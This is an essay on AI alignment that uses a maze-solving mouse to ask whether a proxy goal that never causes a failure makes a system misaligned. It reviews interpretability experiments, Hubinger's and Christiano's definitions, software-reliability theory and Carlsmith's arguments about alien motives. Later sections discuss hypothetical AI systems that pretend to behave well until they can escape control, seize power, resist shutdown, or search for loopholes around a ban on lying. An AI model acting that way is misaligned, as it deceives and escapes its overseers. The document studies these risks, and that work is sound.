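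Jerry Fodor objects in *Against Darwinism* that selection cannot settle the matter, because it cannot distinguish between targets that always coincide. If the flies in a habitat are exactly its "ambient black nuisances", then selecting a mechanism that catches one also selects a mechanism that catches the other. The usual response is that a trait is selected *for* whatever effect caused its success. Hearts pump and also make a thumping noise, but they were selected for pumping because that kept the animals alive.

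*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the training of language models as a form of artificial selection, and the idea also applies to the mouse. The mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese. Reaching the corner earned nothing by itself, so it corresponds to the heart's thump. The evidence is even better than for hearts, because anyone can read the program that assigned the reward. It seems to follow that the function of the mouse's steering is to get it to the cheese, and that the steering malfunctions when the mouse runs past the cheese.

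Knowing what caused the frog's visual system to succeed doesn't settle what its visual state is about. The system responded to small dark moving things and thereby got the frog fed, so both played a causal part. Ruth Millikan looks at what the frog's prey-catching system needed in order to succeed, and concludes that the state is about frog food. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system was able to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so the system can't have been selected for responding to it, and she concludes that the state is about something small, dark and moving.

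Millikan's and Neander's theories are about representations, not goals as such, but they give opposite answers when applied to the mouse. On Millikan's theory, the mouse's goal is the cheese, because reaching cheese is what made the steering successful. Neander's theory implies that the goal is the corner, provided that the steering responds to position and not to the cheese. If Millikan's theory is right, the mouse has had the intended goal all along and is merely bad at pursuing it outside its building. That replaces the mismatch in goals with a hidden defect in skill, but the mouse still runs past the cheese outside its building.

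Other theories give history an even larger role. *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke's earlier work on names, holds that "Paris" refers to Paris because of how people came to use the name. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) applies this view to AI systems. On this view, a system's internal computations would not fix reference. The standard objection is Swampman, an imaginary creature physically identical to an ordinary person but with no past. If history fixes content, Swampman's thoughts may have no content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this case in connection with machine learning.

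In a version with mice, two networks have identical parameters, but one was trained with a reward for cheese and the other with a reward for corners. On a purely historical view, they could have different goals even though they would act alike in every possible maze. This may be a sound way to assign meanings, but it gives a buyer no reason to prefer either network. History is useful to engineers because, as Brown and Young found, an agent's training predicts much of what it will do later, through its effects on the parameters.

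### Looking inside the network

Even if behaviour never differs, there may be a fact about which goal the system has. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as having a mental state that orients behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that two networks can produce the same output by different internal methods. Systems that behave identically might therefore still differ internally.

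The most direct attempt is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the study of the mouse that went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. About halfway through the network, the activity is divided into 128 "channels", each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. In eleven of these channels, the high numbers were at the cheese's location.

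To test whether the mouse used these channels, the researchers replaced their contents with contents recorded in a different maze. They then checked the mouse's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers also raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that number. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all eleven channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

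The researchers described the network as having several goals that depended on context. Three measures of distance in the maze predicted with 82% accuracy which goal it would follow, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The assumption that a system has the proxy goal instead of the intended one was therefore false here. If the cheese had always been in the corner, an inspector who found the cheese channels might have concluded that the mouse sought cheese, which would have been only partly right because it also sought the corner.

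Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, to move to a goal square on a grid written as text. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the contents of each cell from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70% of cells correctly. It placed the goal within two steps of its true position on average, even on the largest grids.

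The decoded maps help distinguish mistakes in pursuing a goal from pursuit of a different goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map that the probe recovered. In those cases, the model seems to have been heading for the goal with an imprecise picture of where things were.

The causal evidence was much weaker than in the maze study. Overwriting the model's activity changed its choice of move only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Arghal and colleagues say that causal links remain to be established. Representing the location of the goal square also doesn't show that the model has the goal of reaching it, since a model with some other goal could carry the same information. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, an inclination that the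 probes had not revealed. They suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals are not directly encoded, because different networks can implement the same goal in very different ways. The experiment suggests that networks with the same goal share no common signature. But it provides little evidence about whether close study of a single network can reveal how it implements its goal, as the maze study did by changing a network's activity and observing the effect.

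Researchers often study a large model through a simpler stand-in trained to imitate its internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, and questions whether finding no "deception circuits" in the stand-in would show that the original is safe.

Inspection also has a limit that better tools may not remove. An inspector can observe the mouse's corner-seeking machinery because it runs in every maze the mouse solves. But the proxy might value the empty corner in the annex behind the door at 0.5 or at −1,000 with no effect on the mouse's route. If the mouse's normal work never activates the part of the network that would settle this value, there is no activity to study. The inspector would have to show the network an annex and see how it responds, which again tests its dispositions.

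### What is left of the mismatch

Only two of these positions eliminate the latent mismatch. One counts only actual behaviour, which would also imply that a glass kept in a padded box for its whole existence is not fragile. The other, in Millikan's style, assigns the mouse the goal that its reward served and treats the mismatch as a defect instead. Dispositional accounts keep the mismatch, as do accounts that look for a state inside the network, Neander's approach, and any form of interpretationism that requires an interpretation to cover untried cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is also compatible with the mismatch if we assume that the mouse plans competently.

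A system may have mechanisms for pursuing both goals rather than a single goal encoded somewhere in the network, and which one it follows may depend on details of the maze. Even so, the mouse's parameters can already make it true that it would run past the cheese in a maze it will never enter. A person can accept that fact and still doubt that this makes the mouse misaligned.

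## Do existing definitions of alignment count such a system as aligned?

Suppose the mouse in the building with bolted dispensers really does have the corner as its goal. Whether it is misaligned depends on the definition of "aligned", and researchers have proposed several, mostly with systems that do go wrong in mind. The mouse meets some of these definitions and fails others. A large group of them don't specify which mazes count, so the mouse could be judged either way under those.

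### Hubinger's 2020 definitions

The most detailed set of definitions comes from Evan Hubinger's forum post *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (2020). Hubinger, who was also first author on "Risks from Learned Optimization", wanted to split alignment into smaller problems so that solving them all would solve alignment. Several of the definitions use the term "behavioural objective", the goal a system appears to pursue. Hubinger identifies it with the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from unlimited data.

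- An agent has **impact alignment** if it doesn't take actions that people would judge to be bad, problematic, dangerous or catastrophic.
- It has **intent alignment** if the optimal policy for its behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans.
- It has **objective robustness** if that same optimal policy is impact aligned with the objective used in training.
- It has **capability robustness** if it performs well on its behavioural objective, even in deployment or off-distribution.
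- A learned optimizer has **inner alignment** if the optimal policy for its internal objective is impact aligned with the training objective.

The mouse is impact aligned, at least if the definition concerns only the actions it actually takes, because nobody objects to it running to the corner where the cheese is. If the definition also covers what the mouse would do in other buildings, the mouse is not impact aligned, because it would run past the cheese and its owners would judge that a bad action.

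Intent alignment is more complicated because it depends on the mouse's behavioural objective. Behaviour in the bolted building fits "cheese" and "corner" equally well, and one critic of defining objectives by behaviour asked how to break such ties. Even if we know that the objective is the corner, we still have to decide where to judge the best corner-seeking policy. The mouse is intent aligned if we judge that policy in the bolted building, where it fetches the cheese every time, but not if we judge it in a maze with the cheese in the middle, where it doesn't. Objective robustness gives the same two answers, since the training reward was for cheese and the designers want cheese.

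Capability robustness is the easy one. The mouse reaches the corner efficiently wherever it can find its way, so it passes on either reading.

Inner alignment doesn't apply to the mouse if it moves by habit instead of searching through possible routes. If it does search, whether it is inner aligned again depends on the range of mazes. Hubinger's 2020 definition, much like the containment condition, lets the internal objective differ from the training objective as long as the best policy for the internal objective is acceptable by the training objective. A corner-seeker can therefore in principle be inner aligned.

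This answers part of an objection in *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization*. A training objective is a criterion for choosing between systems, while a system uses its learned objective to choose between actions, so it is unclear how the two could "agree" on any data, as the 2019 definitions require. A training objective can, however, score the results of a policy.

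In 2022, a contributor to the forum LessWrong described nearly the same case as the bolted dispensers. A system that must leave a maze learns to find a green square, step to the right and, if it is still inside, try another green square. Every maze in deployment has a green square just to the left of the exit. The contributor thought all sides of the debate would call this system inner aligned, because it has the same effects as a system with the right objective. But the contributor also read Hubinger's definition as requiring alignment under any possible distribution of situations. The green-square system would fail that test, because it would search forever in a maze with no green square beside the exit.

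Hubinger's definition can be read both ways. The post calls an agent robust if it performs well on its training objective "even in deployment/off-distribution", as if the two were the same. They differ for this mouse, which performs perfectly in deployment but fails in many mazes outside it.

"Off-distribution" cannot sensibly mean every possible situation. A reader's review of *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* points to the no-free-lunch theorems, which limit how well any learner can do when nothing constrains the situations it may face. Even a mouse that sincerely wanted cheese would fail in some mazes, such as one where the cheese sits on a trapdoor that looks exactly like floor. Any definition that uses the term therefore has to choose some restriction on the range of situations.

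### "Ever actually given"

Hubinger came closest to answering this in the comments under the post, in a discussion of outer alignment, which a training objective has if it captures what people want. The post calls an objective outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. When a reader asked which distribution the infinite data came from, Hubinger added a footnote saying that the model should have optimal loss (the best possible score) on all the data points it ever encounters.

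Hubinger was asked whether the footnote meant all the data points that the model *could* ever encounter, since a model only ever encounters finitely many and could otherwise pass by memorizing the answers. He said no, because "could ever encounter" was stronger than necessary and harder to define, "since it relies on a counterfactual". The model only had to give the optimal answer to every input "that it's ever actually given at any point".

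The follow-up also raised the question of whether the footnote's wording for reinforcement learning covered deployment or only training. The footnote referred to the optimal policy on the Markov decision process that the model actually experiences. (A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an environment: its states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards.) Hubinger answered that the wording covered deployment, but agreed that this was tricky, because the original reward might not be well defined over the whole world, and at that point outer alignment "starts breaking down as a concept".

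Another participant thought the objection about memorization still stood. A memorized list of answers gets a perfect score on any finite set of inputs, but intuitively it isn't intent aligned. The definition requires *all* optimal models to be intent aligned, so one that isn't would disqualify the objective. Such a list exists for every objective, so if no list is intent aligned, no objective is outer aligned.

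The list is a problem for the definition even though training could hardly produce it without seeing every future input in advance, because the definition concerns an ideal limit. The mouse raises the same problem without anything as artificial as a list. Suppose the cheese was in the corner in every training maze and is in the corner in every maze of the bolted building. The corner-seeking mouse then does optimally on every maze it is ever given. If a reward for cheese is outer aligned, every mouse that does this well must be intent aligned, including this one. Anyone who denies that this mouse is intent aligned must say that the cheese reward is not outer aligned, even though cheese is exactly what the designers want. Hubinger's insistence on actual inputs therefore makes it awkward to call the mouse misaligned.

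The two halves of the footnote also give different results when a divergent case is possible but doesn't happen. In the building where the cheese is very occasionally in a side passage, a mouse that never meets such a maze has acted optimally on every input it was given. But the MDP includes the probability of the side passage whether or not it comes up, and the optimal policy for that MDP would check there after finding the corner empty, so the mouse fails by that standard. An MDP describes what might happen next, so referring to the "actual" MDP brings back some of the counterfactuals that Hubinger wanted to avoid.

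In a related exchange about how often inputs occur, one participant argued that if training optimizes an average and deployment supplies a vanishing share of the data, then in the limit the best policy is whatever was best in training. Another replied that in supervised learning, where each answer gets its own score, a perfect loss requires a correct answer to every input, however rare. For reinforcement learning, one could refer to the optimal policy for the MDP that the model will encounter over its whole existence.

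The definition of intent alignment also depends on counterfactuals. Unlimited data on a system's behaviour would have to include its behaviour in situations it never meets. Otherwise, the data would fit two objectives for the mouse equally well, reaching the corner and reaching the cheese.

### Safe at what level of power?

In the same thread, Joe Carlsmith asked what it means for an objective, as opposed to an agent, to be aligned (*All of Joe Carlsmith's Comments + Replies*). It might mean that an agent does nothing bad when it does well on the objective. Whether that holds depends on how well the agent does and what opportunities it has. A weak robot that wants to beat someone at chess just makes good chess moves, while a stronger one might work out how to drug its opponent's tea. Alternatively, it might mean that the agent would do nothing bad however powerful it became and whatever opportunities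 it had. Carlsmith thought people often mean something like this, especially when they have an intelligence explosion in mind, but it is a different requirement from doing no harm given the abilities and constraints "that will in fact be relevant".

Hubinger first responded by defining intent alignment in terms of outer alignment. Carlsmith pointed out that the post already defined outer alignment in terms of intent alignment, so Hubinger rewrote the definition to refer to optimal policies. This removed the circularity but did not settle the question of power, because the optimal policy depends on what the agent can do.

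Suppose that, in the building with the annex, the mouse wants to reach any top-left corner, the sooner the better, but the annex door is too heavy for it to open. Its best available policy is to run to the cheese, and it does so every time. A stronger mouse with the same goal would push the door open and sit in the annex's empty corner. The objective is therefore harmless in this building under a definition that considers only the mouse's actual strength, but not under one that considers any strength it could have.

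So even a complete list of the mazes in deployment isn't always enough to tell whether an objective is aligned, because the answer can also depend on the abilities of the system pursuing it.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

In the 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition concerns the system's motives, so an aligned system can still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect.

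Christiano adds that he means the definition *de dicto*, not *de re*. Philosophers use these Latin terms for two readings of a sentence such as "Ann is trying to buy the fruit that Bob wants". On the *de dicto* reading, Ann's aim is to buy whatever fruit Bob wants. On the *de re* reading, Bob wants a particular fruit, say oranges, and Ann is trying to buy oranges, though she may never have heard of Bob. Christiano's example is a system that goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. He counts the system as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is.

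The mouse is nearly the reverse of this case. It does exactly what its designers want, but it isn't trying to do what they want, because it doesn't know they want anything. So it isn't aligned on Christiano's definition, whatever building it is in.

A mouse with the *intended* goal would fail for the same reason, because it would be trying to get cheese, not trying to do what anyone wants. Taken literally, the *de dicto* definition doesn't distinguish the proxy from the intended goal in an agent this simple. It suits systems that can represent an operator's wishes, such as an assistant that reads instructions.

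The *de re* reading gives more support for calling the corner-seeker aligned, but how much more depends on how one describes what the designers want. The mouse is trying to do what they want if they want it to take this route now, but if they want it to fetch cheese, it is trying to do something else that happens to have the same result.

Christiano calls his definition very imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. It is unclear, for example, how the definition applies to an assistant that wants high scores and is trying to do what its operator wants only as a means of getting them. Taken literally, the definition would count this assistant as aligned for as long as its scores depend on the operator's wishes, which is probably not what most people want from a motivational definition.

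On this approach, the situations that will arise don't matter directly, because the mouse has its motive now. But on a dispositional account of desire, other mazes matter indirectly, because what the mouse would do in them helps determine what that motive is.

### Two ways of framing the problem

Alignment researchers have also disagreed about what the smaller problems are. Hubinger's approach became known as "objective-focused". On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described outer alignment as matching the loss function (the measure developers train a model on) to human goals, and inner alignment as matching the model's own objective to the loss function.

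The "generalization-focused" approach, associated with Rohin Shah, first author of "Goal Misgeneralization", doesn't rely on the idea of an internal objective. Developers first need a system that behaves as they want on the training distribution. They then need it to behave acceptably, or at least not catastrophically, on any input. Shah calls this second problem "inner alignment", and it applies to systems that act from habit as well as those that search.

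The behavioural approach is stricter in one respect, because it covers every input and not just those in deployment, but it sets a lower standard outside normal conditions. A corner-seeking mouse that runs past the cheese is useless but not catastrophic, so it may well pass even in mazes where it fails completely at its job. A coding assistant that would sabotage its company's servers in some bizarre circumstance would not pass, even if that circumstance never arose. Under the objective-focused approach, both systems have the same kind of fault, because each has an objective that differs from the one it was trained on.

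The two approaches also differ in which rewards they count as outer aligned. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a reward for reaching the corner and a reward for reaching the cheese produce the same scores and therefore the same mouse. The generalization-focused approach counts both rewards as outer aligned, because the scores a reward would have given in other mazes don't affect the result of training. Under the objective-focused approach, only the reward for reaching the cheese is clearly outer aligned, unless one considers only mazes with the cheese in the corner.

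John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has defended a view that makes the verdict depend on training instead. He argues that if the training objective and the training situations are right, inner alignment can fail only because training stopped short of the best possible result. If every training maze had its cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse was already optimal in training, so it has no inner alignment failure, even if it later runs past cheese in another building. But if one training maze in a hundred had its cheese elsewhere, and training ended before the mouse learned to look for it, the mouse is inner misaligned, even if it only ever works among bolted dispensers and never makes a mistake.

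*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* gives a reason for tying alignment to data in this way. It treats the training objective, the data and any prior (the assumptions a learner starts with) as a single unit, because changing one can have the same effect as changing another. On this view, the question of what the designers want has no definite answer until someone also states the situations in which they want it.

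Christiano doubts that the categories of outer and inner alignment apply to finished systems. In an interview quoted in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he says that one generally can't look at a system and tell which part is outer alignment and which part is inner, and that he mostly uses the terms to talk about a particular kind of alignment strategy. The post also denies that an agent must be aligned precisely to its loss function.

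The table shows whether each definition counts a mouse that competently seeks the corner as aligned. "Any maze" excludes mazes with trapdoors or other tricks that would also defeat a mouse that wanted cheese.

| Definition | If only the bolted building counts | If any maze counts |
|---|---|---|
| Impact alignment | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Intent alignment | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Objective robustness | Passes | Fails |
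| Inner alignment, if the mouse searches | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Christiano, *de dicto* | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| Shah's standard of acceptable behaviour | Passes | Passes, if a missed cheese is acceptable |

### Definitions that state their range

Some definitions do specify which situations count. In his 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways on any of the inputs it will in fact receive. The mouse easily meets this definition. So does a far more dangerous system that would seize power if it ever saw a good opportunity, provided that none of its inputs presents one.

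Carlsmith explained in a later comment that practical PS-alignment depends on how several variables interact, including a system's capabilities, which developers could limit. The report also discusses controlling a system's circumstances so that its incentives don't favour seeking power. Under this definition, developers can make a system aligned without changing its goals, just as an owner can make the corner-seeking mouse reliable by bolting down the dispensers.

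Carlsmith's essay *What Is It to Solve the Alignment Problem?* also defines success by what actually happens. Carlsmith would consider this particular concern resolved if people avoided a bad takeover by AI and gained access to the benefits of superintelligent AI, even if a latent mismatch remained. The essay adds that people who want to build still more capable systems will probably need help from the existing ones, for instance in aligning the next generation. Such work is part of deployment too, so a mismatch that affected it would not be latent.

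The formal conditions of Abdel Sadek and colleagues and of Friedl and colleagues specify the range of situations more exactly, though they define agreement between goals, not alignment itself. A definition of alignment modelled on them would specify a set of situations, how likely each is, the system's abilities and the largest acceptable loss. The corner-seeking mouse would then be aligned in the bolted building, with zero regret, and misaligned in a building with scattered cheese. A buyer who knew both facts could still ask which should decide whether to call the mouse aligned.

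## What is the case for calling it aligned, or at least safe enough?

An owner who will only ever use the mouse among bolted dispensers has a simple reason to judge it by how it behaves in that building, since it will never fail there. Engineers routinely judge a product by how it performs under the conditions in which it will be used. Software engineers have precise terms for this, because almost every large program contains mistakes and most do little harm. Some alignment researchers have made similar arguments about AI systems whose motives are strange or partly wrong.

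### Faults that never cause a failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes "fault" from "failure", which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise.

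A payroll program that records years by their last two digits has a fault from the start. If it ever has to subtract 1998 from 2001, the fault produces an error, a length of service of minus 97 years, and if nothing catches the error, somebody gets the wrong pay. If the company scraps the program in 1995, the fault stays dormant. The mouse's corner goal is a dormant fault of this kind while the dispensers stay bolted in place. The machinery that steers the mouse to the corner runs in every maze, but it never sends the mouse anywhere it shouldn't go.

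Reliability also depends on circumstances. *Software Reliability Theory* defines it as the probability that software will run without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. The same program can therefore be reliable for one customer and unreliable for another. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from site to site. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) calls a quantitative description of how a system will be used an "operational profile" and proposes that developers divide their effort according to it.

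The chance of never seeing a failure depends heavily on the profile, and it can be calculated in the same way as the mouse's chance of never meeting the side passage. Suppose one in a million requests triggers a fault at an accounts office, and one in a hundred does at a warehouse. Over 1,000 requests, the accounts office has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failure, while the warehouse, running the same code, has a chance of about 0.004%.

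Real programs contain many faults that hardly ever show up. *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, 2005) describes a 1980s study in which Adams examined how often individual faults showed up in large IBM systems. Many did so only about once in every 5,000 years of running. Littlewood says more than 60% of the faults were this rare, whereas Littlewood and Strigini, who seem to be describing the same data, say about a third. Either way, the systems contained many thousands of such faults and still ran acceptably. Littlewood also notes that commercial software has around 30 faults per thousand lines, which would give Windows XP more than a million. Yet Windows went from about 300 hours between failures to about 3,000 while it grew larger and more complex.

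Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. Adams concluded that once a program has had hundreds of months of use, a typical customer is better off repairing most faults after they cause trouble than looking for them in advance. The owner of the corner-seeking mouse could similarly argue against retraining it, because retraining might replace a mismatch that never shows with one that does.

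Rarity on one machine is less reassuring when there are many machines or when a failure would be terrible. A fault that occurs on average once in 5,000 years of operation has about a 0.2% chance of showing up on one computer in ten years, but across 10,000 computers it shows up about twice a year. Littlewood gives the requirement for flight control in civil aircraft as a failure probability of one in a billion per hour, and this fault is about 23 times too frequent for that. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, so a failure rate that is acceptable in office software can be too high for an aircraft. A mismatch that shows very rarely may therefore fail this test, while one that truly never shows passes at any severity because its failure rate is zero.

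A deeper objection is that a programming fault has no goal. The IBM systems did not seek out the odd combinations of events that triggered their faults, whereas the mouse that loosened the annex door on Monday created the situation in which its goal and its designers' goal diverged. An operational profile is a good guide only if the fault does not influence the profile. Some proxies meet this condition. A mouse that wants the top-left corner of its maze reaches it wherever the cheese is, so it gains nothing from scattered cheese, and mazes with scattered cheese turn up as accidentally as the events that triggered IBM's faults. But if a system can achieve its proxy goal better when that goal diverges from the intended one, it has a reason to bring about such cases. The usual worry is power, because more of it would help a system with almost any large aim.

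### From strange motives to dangerous behaviour

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses that worry. He wrote the essay in November 2025, shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he summarizes it, the book argues that current methods produce AI systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training. The world such a system would most like is worthless to humans, and a superintelligent system could take over and create it.

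Carlsmith finds the part about strange drives plausible. He calls motives "alien" when they are not built on human concepts. A system that wanted only paperclips would count as human-like if its concept of a paperclip matched the human one. An alien motive that leads to good behaviour in training is therefore a proxy in the familiar sense, and Carlsmith asks whether having one is enough to make a system dangerous.

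His answer depends on which inputs matter. "Rogue" behaviour includes resisting shutdown and seizing power, and an input is dangerous if it gives the system a real chance to go rogue. Suppose a system follows instructions on safe inputs, isn't merely pretending to be well behaved, and has instructions that rule out going rogue. To be safe on the dangerous inputs it will actually receive, it must either keep following its instructions or do something else that isn't catastrophic. For example, a system that came across an unguarded password and wrote a poem about it would be malfunctioning, but not dangerously.

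Carlsmith says that alien motives imply odd behaviour on some hypothetical inputs. Anyone who argues that such motives will lead to disaster also has to show that those inputs will occur and that the odd behaviour will consist of seizing power. In a latent mismatch, those inputs never occur.

Image classifiers are Carlsmith's main evidence that a system can work by alien methods and still be adequate. Small changes to a picture that would never fool a person can make a classifier misread it, so it evidently doesn't recognize cats the way people do. It can still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those it trained on. Carlsmith compares choosing a picture that contains a cat with choosing an option that fits a common-sense reading of some instructions. He doesn't see why the second task should be much harder to extend to new cases, as long as the training examples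 are accurate and the system isn't scheming. He assumes that an advanced system will know which options fit, and he doubts that its habit of choosing them would be unusually fragile.

Carlsmith grants that a system able to destroy the world must meet a far higher standard than a cat classifier. A reader of his essay objected to the comparison itself, arguing that a system that wants reward will behave well while it can't escape its overseers' control, but may behave differently once it can. On this view, one should ask what the system is trying to achieve, because extrapolating from its past behaviour will mislead. Carlsmith treats good behaviour that is meant to mislead as a separate danger, and says he is very worried about it. That is fair as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, since he thinks their argument doesn't mainly depend on deception. But someone deciding whether to deploy a system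 can rely on his conclusion only as far as they can be confident that the system isn't pretending.

Carlsmith also appeals to experience with chatbots, which by 2025 mostly behaved well on requests that differed from their training data. If strange drives produce that behaviour, then they can carry over to new situations well enough, at least sometimes. He complains that pessimists count every bizarre incident as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count the absence of incidents as evidence that it is easy. The same reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had not expected bad cases so early, so good behaviour from weaker systems does little to change their minds. Both can be right, since good behaviour on ordinary requests is evidence about dangerous inputs only if the two are similar. Carlsmith thinks the leap from one to the other need not be as large as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose.

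### Honesty and schmonesty

To isolate the effect of an alien concept, Carlsmith imagines two AI systems that differ only in that one cares about honesty and the other about "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour throughout training and testing but departs from honesty in certain other cases. The second system isn't faking anything. If the honest system is safe partly because it refuses to lie even when a lie would bring it power, does replacing honesty with schmonesty make it unsafe?

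A difference between an AI's concept of honesty and the intended one makes the system unsafe only if the two concepts give different verdicts in the situations where honesty was keeping the system safe. They agreed in training, and they may agree there too. People's concepts differ in much the same way. Carlsmith's Bob and Sally both care a great deal about honesty and agree in practically every everyday case, but they would disagree about some far-fetched ones. If you trust Sally to be honest in some unusual situation, the difference between their concepts isn't by itself a reason to expect Bob to lie in it.

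The example assumes that the honest system already has no technically honest way of taking over and doesn't build a second system to lie on its behalf. Carlsmith acknowledges that this may be hard to achieve. He argues that if developers manage it with a human concept, a slightly different concept won't necessarily undo their work. The example provides no evidence of how often it would.

The risk depends largely on where the two concepts differ, so counting the cases where they differ is a poor way to measure it. Suppose one version of schmonesty permits false statements in verse, and another permits statements that are true but misleading. A system trained on short factual questions might look perfectly honest with either. The first version would probably never matter, but the second would allow the kind of deception most useful to a system with something to hide, even if both departed from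 honesty in equally many cases.

We also have more reason to trust Bob than the schmonest system. Bob and Sally have similar brains and learned the word "honest" in similar ways, so their agreement in everyday cases is good evidence that they will agree in others. Carlsmith accepts that we are less certain how an alien concept will apply, but he replies that human concepts also vary and still work, so some variation must be tolerable. He considers it an open question whether the variation in AI systems falls within the tolerable range, and notes that researchers can study this by training a system on one set of options and testing it on another.

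Carlsmith also thinks pessimists have not argued for part of their case. They have long argued that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future if a powerful system optimizes for them hard enough. He knows of no comparable argument that a slight change in what makes a system accept correction would make it seize power, given that the two versions behave identically in training and testing.

### Motives that filter and motives that maximize

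Carlsmith tolerates errors in some kinds of motives but not others. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that a system optimizing extremely hard for a slightly wrong long-term outcome would create a nearly worthless world. His tolerance applies to a system that follows instructions safely, and whose safety would come mainly from motives about actions. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish such a system from one fit to run the world unsupervised.

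A person with a rule against lying uses it as a filter. They reject any action that would be a lie and choose among the rest on other grounds, normally without looking for the most honest one. They will refuse to lie today even if refusing will predictably lead them to tell five lies next week, whereas someone trying to minimize the number of lies would lie today.

How much a slightly wrong concept matters depends on how it is used. A program that sorts pictures using a slightly wrong concept of a cat makes a mistake only when a picture falls where the concept is wrong. A program that uses the same concept to search for the most catlike image possible looks among extreme and unusual images, where the concept has been corrected least. Carlsmith therefore suspects that sorting doesn't require a concept as close to the right one, and refusing rogue actions seems to him more like sorting.

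Even if a capable system ended up maximizing and looked for the most honest action available, Carlsmith argues, that action would have no obvious connection with taking over the world. Nor would the most "schmonest" action, the one that best fits the proxy for honesty, though the two may well differ. A system that pursues a distant outcome has a reason to gather power along the way, whatever the outcome is, but a system that wants its present action to have a certain quality has no such reason by default.

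He makes an important exception in a footnote. An error in a rule is a serious problem if the rule is all that stops a system from pursuing something else. This will often be the case, since customers will want AI systems that work hard towards results over months or years, and pursuing those results will push the systems towards any gaps in the rule.

### Routes around a forbidden action

Suppose an assistant's task is to make as much money as it can without lying. If lying would have been profitable, the assistant has a reason to look for something nearly as profitable that doesn't quite count as a lie. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Blocking particular actions does not remove the motive for them, so each new prohibition may only redirect the system to the next-best option.

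Suppose schmonesty wrongly permits one dishonest plan in 1,000, at random. An assistant that considers a single dishonest plan has a 0.1% chance of finding that schmonesty permits it, but an assistant that searches 1,000 of them for a plan that passes has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Searching raises the risk this much even though the concept is the same and would classify randomly chosen plans very well.

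Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for AI systems that pursue long-term results and still accept correction. One of his replies is that the problem isn't specific to alien motives. A system with human ideals of honesty and respect for law might also find a way to take over that those ideals permit, if it had enough options. This is a good reply to the claim that strangeness is the problem, but it doesn't make either system safer. An alien rule may also be worse in practice, because its gaps are in places people wouldn't think to look.

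His more reassuring reply is that the number of routes is partly up to the developers. In the example, if only ten dishonest plans are workable, the chance that at least one of them passes falls from 63% to about 1%. Whether a system goes rogue depends, in Carlsmith's scheme, on four things:

- its ambition, or how much it wants the power it could gain;
- its satisfaction with the best option that isn't rogue;
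- its inhibition about the particular steps that going rogue would require;
- its aversion to the consequences of trying and failing.

He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a superintelligent system could take over with almost no effort or risk, so that even a trace of ambition would be enough to make it try. If the routes to takeover are few and risky, a modest inhibition and the risk of failure may outweigh a modest ambition. This reply is much stronger for systems of intermediate ability than for a superintelligence, which might find routes that no developer had thought to close.

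Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to make the prohibition absolute. A system that put avoiding lies above everything else might spend all its effort reducing the tiniest chance that something it said would count as a lie, and never do its work. He prefers to give the prohibition a finite weight. Developers would then have to set that weight high enough to outweigh the prospect of power, but not so high that the system becomes too cautious to be useful.

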